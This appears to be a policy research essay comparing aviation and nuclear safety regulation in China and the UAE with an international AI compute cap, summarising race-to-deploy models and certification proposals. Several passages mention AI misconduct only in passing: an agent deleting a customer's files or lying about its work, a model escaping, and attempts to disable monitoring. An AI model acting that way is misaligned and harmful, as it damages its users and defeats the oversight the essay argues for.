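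Smaller incidents happen often enough to be informative, but the count depends on who reports them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, runs a system for countries to share incident reports. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to People's Republic of China* (2010) found that China's reports came from the China Atomic Energy Authority, which promotes the industry, without input from the safety regulator. The reviewers worried that important problems might not be reported in enough detail. By 2016 the regulator could file reports itself.

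### Why competitors help the least careful

Ding and Li's explanation starts with industries where one firm's accident damages all the others. A crash makes passengers nervous about flying with any airline, and a reactor accident in one country can stop construction in another. Careful firms therefore have a selfish reason to make careless ones safer, and international industry associations let them share the cost.

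Suppose an accident anywhere would cost each of ten leading reactor operators $5 billion in closures and new rules. Training and advice that reduced a newcomer's yearly chance of an accident from 3 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000 would be worth $10 million a year to each leader and $100 million a year to the ten together. Each would prefer the other nine to pay. An association that collects fees from every member solves this problem, so the newcomer receives help that no single competitor would have bought for it.

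The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) is the clearest example. Operators from both sides of the Cold War founded it in 1989, three years after Chernobyl. In a WANO peer review, experienced staff from other operators spend a couple of weeks at a power station, watch people work, and report privately to its managers.

Ding told Schmidt Sciences that privacy seems to be important. A badly run plant will show its safety data to other operators, who can put pressure on it, but not if newspapers will print the results. He thinks private shaming works better than public shaming in these industries. But outsiders can't tell whether a private review led to any improvement. Peer review also doesn't guarantee safety, since the owner of the Fukushima plant was a WANO member.

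The Fukushima accident in March 2011 supports the first part of the theory. Within a week, China's State Council had stopped approving new nuclear plants (Tu, 2011, *A Warning for China's Nuclear Sector*), so Chinese companies lost business because of a Japanese company's accident.

### Audits and training in aviation

Aviation authorities and associations could also withhold something airlines wanted. Since 1992 the FAA has judged whether other countries' aviation regulators meet international standards, and airlines from a country that fails cannot add routes to the United States. The International Civil Aviation Organization, another United Nations body, began auditing national regulators in 1999. The airlines' own association started auditing airlines in 2003 and later made passing a condition of membership.

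American companies helped too. In 2004 Boeing and others joined the FAA in a programme to train Chinese aviation officials and staff. Boeing hoped to sell hundreds of aircraft in China, and a string of crashes there would have hurt its sales and reputation.

American aviation protects pilots and mechanics who report mistakes, so that everyone can learn from them. Chinese aviation staff were afraid to report because they expected punishment. According to Ding's early interviews, China responded by punishing people more for failing to report. Reporting became very rigorous, which suggests that a late entrant can adopt a safety practice without adopting the culture that produced it.

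In November 2009, China's aviation regulator received an award for its safety efforts at an international safety conference in Beijing (Flight Safety Foundation, *Civil Aviation Administration of China Recognized for Safety Efforts*, 2009). The crash that killed 44 people came nine months later, so the regulator still had work to do.

### China's shortage of nuclear inspectors

China founded its nuclear regulator in 1984, seven years before its first nuclear power plant began operating, but by 2009 the industry was outgrowing the regulator. The New York Times' *Rapid reactor expansion raises safety concerns* reported in December of that year that China was preparing to build three times as many nuclear plants in the coming decade as the rest of the world combined. The regulator's director, Li Ganjie, warned that "over-rapid expansions" could threaten construction quality and operating safety.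 The government had just detained the president of one of the two state nuclear companies in a $260 million corruption case.

The energy scholar Bo Kong counted 40 people at China's nuclear regulator, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Nuclear expansion in China*, while Dialogue Earth reported 300. Kong may have counted only the headquarters, where the IAEA found 59 staff. Even with 300 staff, China had 27 for each operating reactor, compared with about 35 per reactor in countries with established nuclear industries. It had only eight per reactor if the 26 under construction are included. Reactors under construction need inspectors too, because a badly poured foundation is hard to fix later.

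In July 2010, at China's request, the IAEA sent 22 people, most of them senior regulators from other countries, to review the Chinese nuclear regulator. They concluded that its staff of 250 was "not sufficient to effectively perform its statutory functions". Experienced engineers could earn more in the nuclear industry, so the regulator hired young graduates, trained them and sometimes sent them to work for nuclear companies for a while. The reviewers also wanted it to get better at independently checking companies' safety calculations.

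Other Chinese officials shared these worries. In January 2011 the State Council Research Office urged the country to "keep a clear head" about nuclear growth, according to World Nuclear News' *Maintain nuclear perspective, China told*. In August of that year, Tu warned that China had imported reactor designs from France, Canada, Russia and the United States, and that running so many types was extremely dangerous. Each design has its own weaknesses, and inspectors have to learn them all.

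| IAEA review | Reactors operating | Reactors under construction | Regulator's staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 11 | 26 | 250, plus 230 in its technical centre |
| 2016 | 32 | 24 | More than 1,000 |
| 2025 | 59 | 32 | Short of staff, but no figure given |

The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Mission to China* (2016) called China's nuclear regulator "effective and credible" and closed 33 of the 39 recommendations that reviewers had made in 2010, three of them based on progress so far. More than 1,000 employees had received training, some of it on reactor simulators. The European Union had contributed €2 million and planned to add €3 million.

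Staff had also set up discussion groups on the messaging services QQ and WeChat, where they asked one another for advice. One group exchanged about 1,000 messages a day. Such groups take few resources to run and can pass on tacit knowledge.

The growth in staff was probably smaller than it looks. The 2016 report counts the technical centres as part of the regulator, while the figure of 250 leaves them out. On a like-for-like basis, staff may have only doubled, from about 490 to over 1,000. The growth also took longer than planned. American regulators had heard that Prime Minister Wen Jiabao wanted 1,000 staff by the end of 2010. Dialogue Earth gave the target date as 2012, and the IAEA gave it as 2015.

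China's nuclear regulator caught up partly because the Fukushima accident slowed construction. In 2010 China expected to have around 100 reactors built by 2020, but in 2025 it had 59, with 32 more on the way. Dialogue Earth reported that doubts about whether the regulator could cope returned when construction resumed.

The latest review, IAEA (2025), describes the regulator as "strong, competent and trusted" but repeats the earlier warning about staffing, reporting a shortage caused by the surge in reactors. The regulator would need about 1,600 people just to keep the 2016 ratio of staff to reactors. It is using AI tools to help with decisions and oversight, which the reviewers considered an example to other countries.

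Critics doubt that these reviews are tough enough. WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, ridiculed the IAEA for expressing confidence in the Chinese system in 2010, when the regulator was neither independent nor well paid. The IAEA depends on invitations, and a government is unlikely to invite reviewers who humiliate it. However, the 2010 reviewers said plainly that the regulator had too few staff, and the government then hired more.

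Foreign help and domestic effort both seem to have mattered. Hecker writes that China developed a modern regulatory system through its collaboration with the United States. Brandt and Rawski (2019) credit both international cooperation and China's own upgrading. Neither account isolates the effect of industry associations, the part of Ding and Li's theory that would be most useful to a treaty drafter.

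### A regulator built from nothing

The United Arab Emirates had no nuclear power and no experienced regulator when it decided to build reactors. In 2008 William Travers, who had been the top staff official at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission until 2004, started work on a new authority, according to MEED's *William Travers*. A September 2009 law established it as the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR), and Travers became its director general. In 2011 the IAEA sent 13 senior regulators to review FANR. IAEA (2011) compares FANR's rules with international standards.

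FANR, the UAE's nuclear regulator, spent 18 months reviewing the first application to build reactors there, which ran to 9,000 pages. More than 200 staff and foreign experts spent over 150 person-years on it, according to slides hosted by ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste. That is nearly four working days per page. The review was easier because South Korea had designed the reactors and was already building the same model at home.

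The authority relied heavily on foreign experts at first, and they stayed long enough to train their replacements. NS Energy reports that 77 of the authority's 202 staff came from abroad, including 63 of the 146 in operations. Emiratis later made up 76 percent of a staff of 254, according to Rasheed in *76% of UAE's nuclear regulation workforce comprises Emiratis*.

FANR granted the first operating licence in February 2020 (WAM's *Barakah Nuclear Power Plant's Unit 1 to begin operations*), more than ten years after the nuclear law. A government with plenty of money and a small programme needed about three years to license construction and a decade to license operation. FANR has 254 staff for four reactors, or about 63 per reactor, almost twice the usual number in established nuclear countries. Few states could afford that level of staffing, and states with many reactors would struggle to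 find enough people.

The United Arab Emirates' separate nuclear regulator is an encouraging precedent for a new AI state. But the same country appointed the chairman of its leading AI company to head its AI policy council, so a government that creates a separate regulator for one dangerous technology evidently may not do so for another. Foreign suppliers and governments expected the Emirates to have a credible nuclear regulator before they would help it build reactors, but nobody yet makes a similar demand of countries that buy AI chips.

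### Where standards stayed poor

China's chemical industry did not improve in the same way, even while the same government was overseeing a nearly perfect decade in aviation safety. Explosions at a chemical warehouse in Tianjin killed 173 people in 2015. An explosion at a chemical plant in Xiangshui killed 78 in 2019, a year after national inspectors had listed 13 safety problems there.

One difference is that the chemical industry has thousands of firms, many of them small and unknown abroad. A German chemical company loses little when a Chinese plant explodes, so it has little reason to pay for that plant's safety. Chinese regulators can also monitor a few dozen airlines and a handful of reactor operators much more closely than they can monitor every chemical plant.

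Having an association isn't enough either. After the Bhopal disaster of 1984, chemical companies created Responsible Care, a programme of shared safety and environmental principles. Andrew King and Michael Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) found that American members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. The programme at that time had no real penalty for members who ignored its principles, so they could benefit from its reputation without following them.

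High-speed rail complicates the explanation. Like nuclear power, it had imported technology and the attention of China's leaders, yet a collision near Wenzhou in July 2011 killed at least 40 people and injured more than 190. Tu points out that the trains' control system should have made the collision impossible. China's high-speed railways had no comparable crash in the following decade, even without a body like WANO. Strong pressure from the top of the government may therefore be enough to prevent another disaster after the first, though an association might help prevent the first one.

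### How far the comparison carries over to AI

A shared reputation encourages safety only if customers and the public blame the whole industry for one company's failure. In 2008 Chinese dairy companies sold baby milk contaminated with melamine, and many parents switched to foreign brands. Foreign producers gained from the scandal, so they had no reason to prevent the next one. Most AI failures so far seem closer to the milk scandal than to Fukushima. If one company's agent deletes a customer's files, the customer can move to a competitor's agent the same day.

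A much worse accident could have the opposite effect. If a model escaped and did great damage, governments might well restrict every developer, as China stopped approving reactors after an accident in Japan. This gives incumbents a reason to help followers now, but a weaker one than the airlines had, because no AI accident has yet caused a severe loss of life. Ding observes that other industries have usually created new forms of governance in response to deaths.

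AI developers also compete more directly than reactor operators do. A Chinese power station and a French one don't sell electricity to the same homes, so their engineers can talk freely about what went wrong. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek sell to the same companies across much of the world, and an engineer who explains a safety problem may reveal how the model was trained. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, began in 2023 with four American members, whereas WANO included from the start the Soviet operators who most worried the other members.

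Aviation accidents are hard to hide and easy to count. Investigators can usually recover the flight recorders, and nuclear regulators grade events on a seven-level international scale. AI accidents are easier to hide, and there is no agreed definition of one, which Ding considers an obstacle to preventive work. China's aviation policy of punishing people who fail to report might also work for AI, but a regulator would first have to define what they must report.

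The nuclear figures also show why accident records would be a poor way to judge AI developers. If 600 reactor-years are too few to distinguish an average operator from a very dangerous one, a few accident-free years at ten AI developers would be almost no evidence about their risk of catastrophe. AI regulators would need to count near misses, such as attempts to disable monitoring, much as nuclear regulators study minor faults.

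Late entrants to aviation and nuclear power also benefited greatly from being able to buy safe equipment. Chinese airlines flew aircraft that American or European authorities had already certified, and the United Arab Emirates bought a proven type of reactor. A late entrant to frontier AI trains its own model, and no supplier can certify it. Even the incumbents lack an explicit strategy for controlling AI that matches human ability, so a late entrant could copy them perfectly and still be unsafe.

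China's purchase of the American AP1000 reactor is closer to the situation in AI, because no AP1000 was running anywhere when construction began. Chinese regulators handled this partly by exchanging information with their American counterparts, who were reviewing the same design. AI regulators in two countries could do the same for a new training method if the developer let both of them see it.

The comparison with AI is least reassuring on time. China's airlines took roughly 15 years to go from frequent crashes to a decade without one. China's nuclear regulator took six years to double its staff, and the United Arab Emirates took ten years to go from a nuclear law to an operating licence. AI followers trail the incumbents by roughly three to eight months. Much of the delay in nuclear power came from construction, which gave regulators time to hire and learn, while a three-month training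 run gives them very little.

A treaty could give late entrants time to build a regulator. The Emirates set one up before anyone could start building a reactor, and a compute cap could require the same order. Until outside reviewers approved a country's regulator, its developers would have to train under a lower limit than the full cap. The FAA's route restrictions suggest that such pressure can work quickly. The agency downgraded India's aviation regulator in January 2014, and India had hired enough inspectors and fixed enough problems to regain the top rating in April 2015. But India had been regulating airlines for decades, while a new AI state would have to build its regulator first.

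## Whether followers at the ceiling would have reason to take care

Even in a country with a good regulator and experienced testers, developers might cut corners if caution meant giving up something they badly wanted. A compute cap changes what they can gain from haste, because nobody can get ahead by training a larger model. Formal models of technology races give some idea of how governments and companies might respond. Most describe two states racing for a decisive advantage rather than many companies sharing a market, so applying them to a cap takes extra assumptions.

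### Using a technology before it is safe

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that each want to be the first to use a new technology, such as an AI weapon. Each state's knowledge is at level 1, 2 or 3. In each round, both states see each other's level, then simultaneously choose whether to wait or use the technology, and how powerful a version to use. A state at level 2 can use a level-2 version, at the limit of its knowledge, or a level-1 version, which it understands better. The state with the more powerful version goes first. If the versions are equally powerful, chance decides which state goes first. After each round, each state has a probability α of moving up a level.

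An attempt can win the race, cause a disaster or fail harmlessly. The chance of disaster is δ₀ for a version at the limit of the state's knowledge and a smaller δ₁ for a version one level below that limit. The chance of a harmless failure is σ₁ for a level-1 version and σ₂ for a level-2 version. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without risk.

The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and both get −1 if there is a disaster. Stafford and colleagues call e enmity, and it lies between 0 and 1, so even bitter rivals would rather lose than have a disaster. If the game goes on forever, each state gets −q, where q is smaller than e.

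Suppose that both states are at level 2 and neither is using the technology. Each has an even chance of reaching level 3 first, so waiting costs it e/2 on average. Trying the level-1 version ends the race with probability 1 − σ₁, at a risk δ₁ of disaster. A state will therefore try it if

e(1 − σ₁) > 2δ₁.

A state that is still at level 1 has a worse choice, because even its weakest version carries the higher risk δ₀. If enmity is moderate, the state waits until it catches up. If enmity is high and the weak version has a reasonable chance of working, the state tries that version at once, because it will probably lose otherwise.

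The table works through one of the paper's examples, in which δ₀ is 11 percent, δ₁ is 1 percent, σ₂ is 75 percent and α is 1 percent. It also assumes that σ₁ is 87.5 percent.

| Enmity | What the laggard does | Chance of disaster if the race starts with one state behind | Chance of disaster if the race starts level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Waits, as the leader does | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Waits until it catches up | 7.5 percent | 7.5 percent |
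| 0.95 | Tries at once | 45 percent | 7.5 percent |

At an enmity of 0.95, the race is six times safer once the laggard has caught up. At 0.5, catching up makes the race slightly more dangerous, though by too little to show in the table. This change is small because the leader was already taking the same risk and the first success ends the race. Under a cap, one developer's success would not stop the others from running their models, so each follower that arrived and began taking risks would add to the total risk.

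### When the leader has stopped

The laggard in this model hurries because the leader may win while the laggard waits. A cap removes that reason if the leader also cannot win with the technology it already has. Even a very hostile laggard could then wait until it caught up without losing in the meantime, so a cap could prevent the most dangerous case in the table.

Once the two states are level, their behavior depends on how much they dislike a stalemate. Suppose the cap freezes both at level 2, so neither can ever master the technology. Each state then loses q by waiting, instead of e/2, and will try the level-1 version if q(1 − σ₁) > δ₁. With the numbers in the table, both hold back only if q is below 0.08. Freezing the race therefore makes the states more careful if they dislike a permanent stalemate less than an even chance of defeat, and less careful if they dislike it more.

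Two companies that share a profitable market could probably accept a stalemate, but a government might not if it believed its rival had a military advantage from existing models. A low cap makes this problem worse, because a follower at the ceiling would still be behind the incumbents' older models.

Stafford and colleagues also tried a version of their model that suits AI better, in which no level of knowledge makes the technology fully safe, and got largely similar results. Their main findings held with more than two states.

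### When rivals know they are level

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studies whether knowing a rival's capability makes a race safer. In its model, two states each choose a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is the chance that the state avoids a disaster if it wins. Safety slows a state down, so its performance is its capability minus s. The state with the higher performance is more likely to win, and decisiveness, m, determines how much a small lead helps. A state's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − η if its rival wins safely, and 0 after a disaster.

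When states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart but cut safety drastically to get ahead if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect usually outweighs the second, so openness about capability makes races safer except when decisiveness is high. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a danger of secrecy in a model by Fudenberg and Koh, where hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slow pace.

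A cap would create many rivals who knew they were close to one another. Under the payoffs Emery-Xu and colleagues use, two states that know they are exactly level each choose a safety level of s = 2/(ηm), or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. If η is 0.5, they choose complete safety when m is 4 but accept a 50 percent chance of disaster when m is 8.

A cap helps if it lowers η by making losing less damaging. It may have little effect on m, and in a commercial market a small lead could become more decisive because customers can switch easily. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that a race is more dangerous when the loser's safety matters more relative to the winner's. Losers at a ceiling would keep running their models, so their safety would matter a good deal.

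### What a ceiling takes away and what it leaves

Followers would probably take longer to catch up than their present lag implies. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that a follower advances by its own research, at a rate a, and by copying, which closes a share c of the gap G each month. Once the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy, and it catches up after ln(1 + cG/a)/c months. If copying supplies 80 percent of its progress at first, a follower that is six months behind needs about 12 months to catch up. However, Gan chose the 80 percent to match a 12-month catch-up in a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the 12 months is an assumption rather than evidence of how long catching up would take.

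Delaying a release would also hurt a follower less at a ceiling. Today, Moonshot's best model trails the closed frontier by about three months, so another three months of testing would double its lag. At a fixed ceiling, the company would lose three months of sales from the same delay but could still catch up afterwards.

Followers would still have some reasons to hurry. The first to reach the ceiling could win customers before the others arrived. If followers expected governments to raise the cap later, they would also have reason to reach the ceiling early so that they could start the next stage ahead. A low ceiling would also let in more competitors, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

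Once several developers had similar models, they would compete mainly on price. Suppose running a model costs $1.00 per million tokens, watching for misuse adds 5 cents, and competition has pushed the price down to $1.10. A developer that stops watching doubles its profit, from 5 cents to 10.

Developers could also compete on reliability. A business will pay more for an agent that doesn't delete its files or lie about what it has done, so competition may improve the kinds of safety that customers notice. But customers gain little from the safeguards that stop somebody else from making a weapon, and a developer under price pressure would be most tempted to drop those.

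A newcomer with few customers might publish its weights to attract users, as many followers do now. At the ceiling this would affect the whole market, because other companies could run the published model and charge little more than the cost of the computing. Developers with closed models would then have less money for safety. But fewer firms would train their own models if they could download one at the ceiling. There might be fewer developers to inspect but more unsupervised users.

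A follower might also secretly train beyond the ceiling. In Gan's illustrative example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret advance 3.2, and an open race 1.0. A country that others catch in time ends up in the open race. Restraint is therefore the better choice if the chance of being caught in time is at least 32 percent, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is just under 2.5.

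Inspectors have to discover a secret programme before it gets ahead, and that becomes harder as countries acquire more chips. Such a programme would catch up with a halted leader in 12 months if it began at the start of Gan's pause, but in 5.7 months if it began two years later. Monitoring would have to become more intensive, and after about 19 months it would cost more than restraint is worth. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, could catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which in the example is too expensive from the first day. A cap would therefore become harder to enforce as it brought followers level with leaders in compute. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement possible even with this stronger follower.

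### Certifying states instead of companies

Treaty drafters could give followers another reason to take care by making care a condition of reaching the ceiling. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states whose laws met minimum international standards and who had the capacity to enforce them. In the paper's example, the state would license models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, companies that train large models, and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. National regulators would supervise the companies, and the new organisation would audit the regulators.

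Trade restrictions would enforce certification. Certified states would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell them advanced chips. The organisation could require every member to write these restrictions into law as a condition of certification. Punishing a state that breaks a treaty normally takes political effort, but under this rule the punishment would be automatic and governments would have to act to prevent it.

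A state without its own experts could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, though it would still have to punish any that broke the rules itself. This would suit a state new to frontier AI that could afford to train a model but not to run an institute like Britain's.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, relies more on chips. Under his proposed Secure Chips Agreement, a state could import the most advanced chips only if it had a certified system for regulating frontier AI. He notes that many of the steps in making these chips are each done by only one to three companies, whereas the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

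The threat of losing chips works best under a high ceiling, because a state can hardly buy the 32,000 H100s it needs for a run at 10^26 FLOP without being noticed. A run at 10^24 FLOP needs only 320, which the state may already own or be able to smuggle. A data centre with 1,000 H100s could finish that run in a month, and it would be just small enough to escape licensing in the example of Trager and colleagues.

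Import restrictions have a similar weakness. Officials can turn back an aircraft, but anyone can download published weights, and it is hard to prove which model wrote part of a program. Trager and colleagues accept that governments will have to develop better controls for software.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

Leaders could also offer followers something in return for holding back. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, give the example of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which nuclear powers agreed to share civilian nuclear technology with states that promised not to build nuclear weapons.

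In their model, a leading state and a laggard each decide in every period whether to fund AI research. Research may produce a useful discovery, and it may cause an accident that harms both states. Each discovery has some chance of turning out to be transformative AI, which ends the race, benefits the winner from then on and hurts the loser. Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the pact, both go back to racing permanently.

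If the leader shares its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to race, the laggard saves the cost of research and avoids repeating the leader's accidents, while the leader no longer has to fear being overtaken. Whether they keep to this pact depends on the gap between them. A laggard that is very close would rather race because it might win, and a leader that is far ahead would rather keep its discoveries to itself because the laggard is no threat. In one example, both keep to the pact when the leader is two discoveries ahead, but the laggard breaks it at a gap of one and the leader breaks it at three or more.

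The gap has to be in this middle range only when ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that even a distant laggard would keep doing research. If they are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up. Today's AI market looks more like the first case, since companies well behind the frontier still find customers. The stakes of the race must also be high for the pact to work. When Stafford and Trager reduced the penalty for losing from 4 to 1, the pact failed at every gap because the leader had too little to fear.

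Paying the laggard to stay out is sometimes less reliable than sharing knowledge. A laggard that takes money and does no research falls further behind, until the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this and may refuse the deal. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to race again. Stafford and Trager also found that a pact can survive even when the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research, provided that transformative AI is far off or accidents are damaging enough.

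A cap would upset this bargain. A leader that has stopped advancing has a limited stock of discoveries, and each one it hands over narrows the gap. The followers' own work narrows it further, so by the time they reach the ceiling the leader has little left to offer. Incumbents therefore have the most to offer when a cap begins. They could keep the exchange going by sharing new research on safety, or on medicine and other uses of existing models.

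The history of the nuclear treaty broadly fits the model. The United States and the Soviet Union first wanted only to stop the spread of weapons. Several countries that could have built their own within a decade refused to sign without access to nuclear energy. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them. American and Soviet protection of allies probably explains part of that restraint.

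### Help and outside tests as conditions of entry

A cap could combine these ideas by requiring newcomers to accept technical help and pass an outside test before training at the ceiling. If their limit until then were a tenth of the full cap, they would stay about 30 months behind certified developers, at the nine-month halving time assumed earlier, and most companies would fear that delay more than a fine.

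The help could come from experts on loan. The organisation that Trager and colleagues propose would send them to new regulators. If a newcomer had to work beside experienced testers for several months, its staff would pick up tacit knowledge. The testers would also see how the developer behaved when a test went badly.

The outside test should measure whether the newcomer can find dangerous abilities in a model. Examiners could give the newcomer's testers ten models with hidden dangerous abilities and require them to identify at least eight. A team that finds such abilities nine times in ten would pass 93 percent of the time, while a team that finds them half the time would pass about 5 percent of the time. The examiners would also have to include some harmless models, or a team could pass by calling every model dangerous.

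A developer could pass the test and then stop testing its own models, so certificates would have to expire and outsiders would have to keep evaluating new models. Even so, the threat of losing a certificate is a weaker incentive than the promise of getting one. Withdrawing it would stop the next training run, but the developer would keep the models it had already trained, and nobody could recall weights it had published.

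### Standards that keep rivals out

Incumbents and their governments would have the most influence over the standards, and each month a newcomer waits for approval protects the incumbents' sales. Trager and colleagues regard industry capture as a constant danger. Certifying states makes it harder to write a rule against one company, but it could still shut out a whole country's developers. Trager and colleagues also suggest that the governing board might reserve seats for the most advanced AI states, as the IAEA's board does for the ten most advanced nuclear states. Powerful states might not join without reserved seats, but the seats would also reward a state for reaching the ceiling quickly.

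The best protection is to make the incumbents pass the same tests. The Future of Life Institute found that no company had run controlled trials of harmful uses, so a standard requiring them would have stopped Anthropic and OpenAI as well as their followers. Incumbents would then want achievable requirements, though they might also want ones that are too easy.

Outside evaluation is harder to abuse when the examiners come from several countries and publish the pass mark in advance. Technical help needs a deadline, because incumbents could delay a rival by sending experts late. If the experts missed the deadline, the newcomer could have the right to take the test without them.

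A knowledge pact openly excludes rivals, because the laggard agrees to give up the most valuable technology. Many non-nuclear states objected to the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it let five countries keep weapons that everyone else had to renounce. A compute cap is fairer in this respect because it also restrains the leaders, unless it is set so low that nobody else can match the leaders' older models.

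### States that stay outside

A state that expected to fail certification might never apply for it. Exclusion would hurt a small country that imports its chips and sells its AI abroad, but a country with its own chip factories and a large home market, such as China, could manage much better. Certification therefore needs most of the large markets to take part. Trager and colleagues warn that if a key state left, others might follow or the remaining members might weaken the rules.

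Penalties could also make an outsider more dangerous. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, higher enmity never makes a race safer, and the worst case is a capable laggard that is strongly averse to losing. Refusing to sell chips to an outsider makes it less capable but may also make it more hostile. Certified states could reduce this danger by continuing to share basic safety methods with outsiders while withholding chips and market access. The United States did something similar when it told the Soviet Union about locks for nuclear weapons.

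A knowledge pact gives outsiders a positive reason to join, but leaders have to offer something that followers cannot already download. Stafford and Trager's bargain also involves only two states. With many followers, each would like the others to accept restraint while it kept its own freedom. Outside evaluation partly avoids the need for an outsider's consent, because foreign testers can examine its model once it sells access or publishes the weights, though by then it may be too late to prevent harm.

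### Safety knowledge that makes models stronger

Some safety methods, such as training on human feedback, also improve capability, making a model more useful as well as less harmful. Inspections can leak secrets too, and Trager and colleagues mention the belief that some states used the IAEA to learn about nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager cite evidence that countries which received help with civilian nuclear technology were more likely to pursue weapons. One of the studies they cite also found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely, which is a reason to attach conditions to the help.

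Leaks would do less harm if followers would reach the ceiling anyway, because followers would only get there sooner. A leaked method for getting more capability from the same compute would be a bigger concern, because inspectors who count chips would not notice it. Outside evaluators are less likely than visiting trainers to cause leaks, because they can report their findings without explaining how an incumbent builds its models.

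Sharing safety research can also help an agreement last. In Gan's example, the follower normally does less safety research than the leader. If both countries promise to do the same amount and let inspectors check, keeping to the agreement becomes safer and therefore more valuable. Restraint then lasts about 25 months instead of 19, provided that checking the safety research adds little to the cost of monitoring.

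Safer technology can nonetheless lead people to take risks they would otherwise have avoided, which Stafford and colleagues call risk compensation. In one of their examples, with an enmity of 0.3, both states use their most powerful version if its risk of disaster is below about 17 percent, and neither does if the risk is above about 20 percent. On the same assumptions, a safety method that cut the risk of each attempt from 21 to 16 percent would raise the total chance of disaster from about 4 to 17 percent.

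A better safeguard can increase risk only if a developer was holding back without it. Most followers at the ceiling would already be using their models, so one would make those models less dangerous. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share a safety method until it reduces the risk substantially. That advice applies to open release, because a developer with a partly effective filter could decide to publish weights it would otherwise have kept private. It also applies to the cap, since governments might raise the ceiling because of a method that nobody had tried on larger models.
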